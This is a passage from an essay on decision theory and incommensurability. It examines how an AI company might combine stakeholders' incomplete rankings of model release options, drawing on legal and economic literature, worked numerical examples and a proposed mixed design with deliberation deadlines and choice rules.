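Even if Sunstein is right about the metric, people may still be able to rank their options. Gardbaum, in *Law, incommensurability, and expression*, stresses that one option can be better than another even without a common scale. For example, the stakeholder who looks at harm first would reject any price for harm, but she still ranks all four policies. Objecting to pricing is therefore different from making Ana's assertion.

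In *Incommensurability and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Adler (1998) considered whether incommensurability rules out cost-benefit analysis, which he called a "flourishing practice, desperately in need of a justification". Huang reports that Adler concluded it does not, except possibly because of a psychological worry about treating things as commodities. Craswell, in *Incommensurability, welfare economics, and the law*, likewise denies that incommensurability undermines economic justifications for legal decisions.

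These conclusions would allow a company to use a money total to decide what to do, but they do not show that the total represents Ana's views. A regulator can defend the procedure by its results, such as fewer deaths for the same spending, without claiming that everyone it consulted agrees with the prices.

Adler has since moved away from dollars. Duke Law (2026) reports that for regulating fatal risks he favours a scale of individual well-being that gives extra weight to people who are worse off. This addresses a complaint about distribution, but it does not remove the problem of gaps, because someone still has to place people with incomplete preferences on the scale. The Antwerp survey shows how much can depend on that placement.

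*Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (Herlitz, 2025) outlines a different response, replacing the single measure with one that has several dimensions. The company would report a benefit of 10.5 and a harm of 6 for G+, and a benefit of 4 and a harm of 1 for L. This avoids inventing a weight, but it would also omit rankings that people do make, such as everyone's preference for L over H.

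A group could also call two options roughly equal. Aldred (2002), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, investigates whether this counts as a comparison and thinks its full importance for practical decisions is still unsettled. A company that does this should at least not treat the options as tied.

Courts review many of the regulations that depend on these comparisons. *No best answer?* mentions limits on lead in petrol and on cotton dust in workplaces. According to *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, courts often fail to confront incommensurability, partly because defenders of the idea don't distinguish between lacking a suitable metric and having a commitment that excludes the comparison. The spouse in Raz's example has such a commitment and refuses to weigh companionship against money. More research might produce a better metric, but it would not release anyone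 from a commitment.

Lawmakers can still act when outcomes cannot be ranked. Mather argues in *Law-making and Incommensurability* that incommensurability leaves many legislative choices open and rules out only dogmatism and undue righteousness. AI companies could take the same view, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have let anyone record that two outcomes cannot be ranked.

### When a group must not fill a gap

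If nobody ranks two options, a complete ranking includes a judgement that nobody has made. Pareto\* already prevents this, whether or not the stakeholders regard the gap as final. A ban on filling asserted gaps adds to Pareto\* only when some people rank the pair and others assert that it cannot be ranked.

G+ and L are such a pair. If the group ranks L higher, it reports a judgement that Cleo has made and Ana denies. Kurata and Nakamura argue that people who withhold a judgement have some reason to, and that a group should take account of that reason. Ana has done more than withhold a judgement, because her answer conflicts with the group's.

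But Cleo has also thought about the pair, and leaving it unranked sets her conclusion aside. Ana's position is no more modest than Cleo's, since both are claims about value and either could be wrong. If Ana has counted the same harm twice, a ban could also leave the pair unranked permanently, even though a short conversation could have corrected her.

How serious these objections are depends on whose assertion counts:

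- **Everyone's.** This protects only pairs that nobody ranks, so it adds nothing to Pareto\*.
- **Any one person's.** This gives every stakeholder a veto, and in a large group most of the ranking could disappear.
- **A majority's.** This is harder to abuse, but it would overrule Ana, and it could overrule a small community that bears most of the harm.
- **That of the people most affected.** They will live with the result, so they have a strong claim. But someone has to decide who they are, and a competitor may be greatly affected because it would profit from a delay.

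Ignoring all such answers would not be neutral either. In the Antwerp survey, people in worse health were more likely to answer "I don't know". Burone and Decancq attribute this to the greater distance between these respondents' lives and the imaginary ones with perfect health. A company that discarded these answers when consulting people about a medical system might lose the views of the sickest patients more often than those of the healthy.

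The group can keep a mistaken assertion from becoming permanent by deciding in advance how to reopen it. Ana should be able to withdraw hers at any time. Anyone else should be able to reopen it by offering a reason or fact that is not yet on record and bears on how to compare the two outcomes. A new forecast would create a different pair of outcomes, so it would not reopen the assertion. The assertion should also expire on a fixed date, perhaps at the next major model, when everyone answers again. Until then, the company should not keep asking Ana the same question.

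A ban on filling one gap can also disrupt the rest of the ranking. Suppose two other stakeholders join Ana, and both put G+ first, H second and L third because they want either everyone or no one to have the model. A majority ranks G+ above H and H above L, so transitivity requires the group to rank G+ above L. If the group may not do this because of Ana's assertion, it has to give up transitivity or leave one of the other two pairs unranked, against the majority's ranking.

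### One ranking to justify and another to act on

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe a decision maker who can have both an incomplete ranking and a complete one. The first contains the comparisons that she can convince others are right. The second contains the comparisons that others cannot convince her are wrong, and it is complete because she eventually has to act.

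In their model, the decision-maker does not know the exact probabilities. Suppose a release is worth 10 if attackers fail to adapt and −5 if they succeed, and the chance that they succeed is between 20% and 80%. The expected value of the release is then between −2 and 7, while holding the model back is worth 0. As in Bewley's model, a comparison must hold at every plausible probability, so she cannot justify either policy over the other. To act, she compares the worst expected values, −2 and 0, and holds the model back. If the chance that attackers succeed were at most 60%, the expected value of the release would be at least 1, and both relations would favour it.

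Two conditions connect the relations:

- **Consistency:** if she can justify that x is at least as good as y, the ranking for action agrees.
- **Caution:** if she cannot justify that an uncertain option is at least as good as a certain one, the ranking for action puts the certain option at least as high.

Given standard axioms for each relation, Gilboa and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the relations use the same set of probabilities and the ranking for action compares worst cases.

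The proposal suits a company that wants to be open about its reasons. It could publish one ranking it can justify to all its stakeholders, with G+ above G and every release above H, and another it uses to decide. Danan's pair of rankings for a group has the same structure. But Gilboa and colleagues model a single person and assume she can rank any two certain outcomes. The gaps in her ranking all come from unknown probabilities, whereas Ana cannot rank two outcomes that she knows in full.

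A company could adapt the model by replacing the probabilities with weights on harm, though the theorem does not cover this use. The group's worst case would then be a weight of about 1.47, which puts L first. H would correspond to an option with a certain outcome, because its score is zero at every weight. Caution would therefore place H at least as high as any release that scores below zero at some weight the group accepts. For Nora, whose weights run from 1.5 to 1.8, holding the AI model back would rank above general release, even though she ranks neither above the other.

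Caution thus favours holding back, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that it is far more demanding than Consistency. A company could drop Caution and use only some of the acceptable weights, or just one, but would then have to say which. The ranking for action therefore involves the same kind of value judgement as choosing α. With two rankings, the company at least avoids attributing this judgement to its stakeholders.

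### The same stakeholders under each design

The table applies the designs to the choice between G+ and L, using the group's averaged range. It also includes a case where new forecasts cut the benefit of both forms of general release by 2, to 8 for G and 8.5 for G+. Ben and Cleo then prefer L, while Ana still asserts that G+ and L cannot be ranked. One such assertion is enough to forbid a ranking. If G+ and L remain unranked, the company holds a vote between them and allows abstentions.

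| Design | Original forecasts: ranking | Policy | New forecasts: ranking | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require, α = 0 | L above G+ | L | L above G+ | L |
| Require, α = 0.5 | G+ above L | G+ | L above G+ | L |
| Permit | Unranked | L, by 1 vote to 0 | L above G+ | L |
| Forbid | Unranked | L, by 1 vote to 0 | Unranked | L, by 2 votes to 0 |

With the new forecasts, the company carries out L under every design. The designs differ only in whether the company may tell the public that the group considers L better. Even if that statement is forbidden, Ben's and Cleo's votes still decide the policy. With the original forecasts, a complete ranking can lead to the one result that no stakeholder supports, depending on α.

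Permitting gaps in the ranking seems the safest general rule of the three, because it avoids invented comparisons and doesn't let one person erase everyone else's. Its weakness is that it treats Ana and Ben alike.

### A mixed design

A company could treat the two kinds of gap differently. The following design is this text's own construction, assembled from the ideas above, and nobody has tested it:

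1. Before it collects any answers, the company publishes a deadline for deliberation, the share of stakeholders whose assertion keeps a pair unranked, and a choice rule.
2. For each pair, stakeholders rank the options, call them equal, answer "not yet" or answer "these cannot be ranked". Those who answer "not yet" say what would help them decide.
3. Pairs with "not yet" answers go to deliberation until the deadline, unless no possible answer could change the group ranking or the policy.
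4. After the deadline, a pair stays unranked if enough people assert that it cannot be ranked. For other pairs, the group applies its usual ranking rule, which may still leave gaps.
5. The company uses the choice rule to select one of the maximal options, and says that it has chosen this option without ranking it first.

Suppose the required share is one third, the deadline is in six weeks, and the choice rule is a vote that allows abstentions, with ties broken by drawing lots. Ana answers that G+ and L cannot be ranked, Ben answers "not yet", and Cleo prefers L. Ana is one third of the group, so the pair will stay unranked.

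Ben's evidence would not have changed that anyway, because the threshold of 1.3 would lie inside the group's averaged range even if he settled on a weight of 1.0, where the range would end at 1.33, or 1.4, where it would begin at 1.18. But his evidence can change the policy. If he learns nothing, L wins on Cleo's vote. If his range narrows to 1.0–1.15, he votes for G+, and the company draws lots. If it narrows to 1.32–1.4, L wins by two votes to none. Six weeks of deliberation may therefore be worthwhile, and the company can start with limited release in the meantime if it can reverse that policy.

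If the choice rule selected the maximal option with the least harm, it would select L whatever Ben found, and the company could skip the deliberation.

In a group of only Ben and Cleo, the gap would be purely tentative. If deliberation narrowed Ben's range to 1.32–1.4, the averaged range would run from about 1.34 to 1.45, and the group would rank L above G+. The group would then have reached a judgement as well as chosen a policy.

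The design relies on stakeholders to label their own gaps correctly, and no experiment has yet shown that people can do this. Stakeholders also have a reason to mislabel gaps on purpose. A competitor who wants a delay can answer "not yet" to everything, and one who wants to block a ranking can answer "these cannot be ranked". Burone and Decancq raise a similar concern about their own subject, that people might exaggerate their incompleteness if wide ranges brought them priority.

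The six-week deadline is also arbitrary, because a stakeholder who needs eight weeks gets the same treatment as one who will never decide. The company should not expect deliberation to settle everything either. *Tragic Incommensurability and Legal Judgment* argues that procedures for reaching consensus cannot wholly neutralise tragic conflicts of value, and that the law loses something important if it rejects incommensurability on principle.

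The number of answers needed grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options make 45 pairs, so 20 stakeholders would have to give 900 answers, many of them with reasons. A company would probably have to discard clearly inferior options first, and whoever chose which ones to discard would influence the result.

The design also still requires the company to make a value choice. The company no longer has to pick an α to rank G+ against L, but it has to pick a choice rule, and a least-harm rule favours L just as an α of 0 does. If the company uses that rule for every model, its policies will look the same as those of a company that believes harm should get the heaviest weight. The stakeholders' judgements would be recorded accurately, but the people who live with the policies might see no difference.
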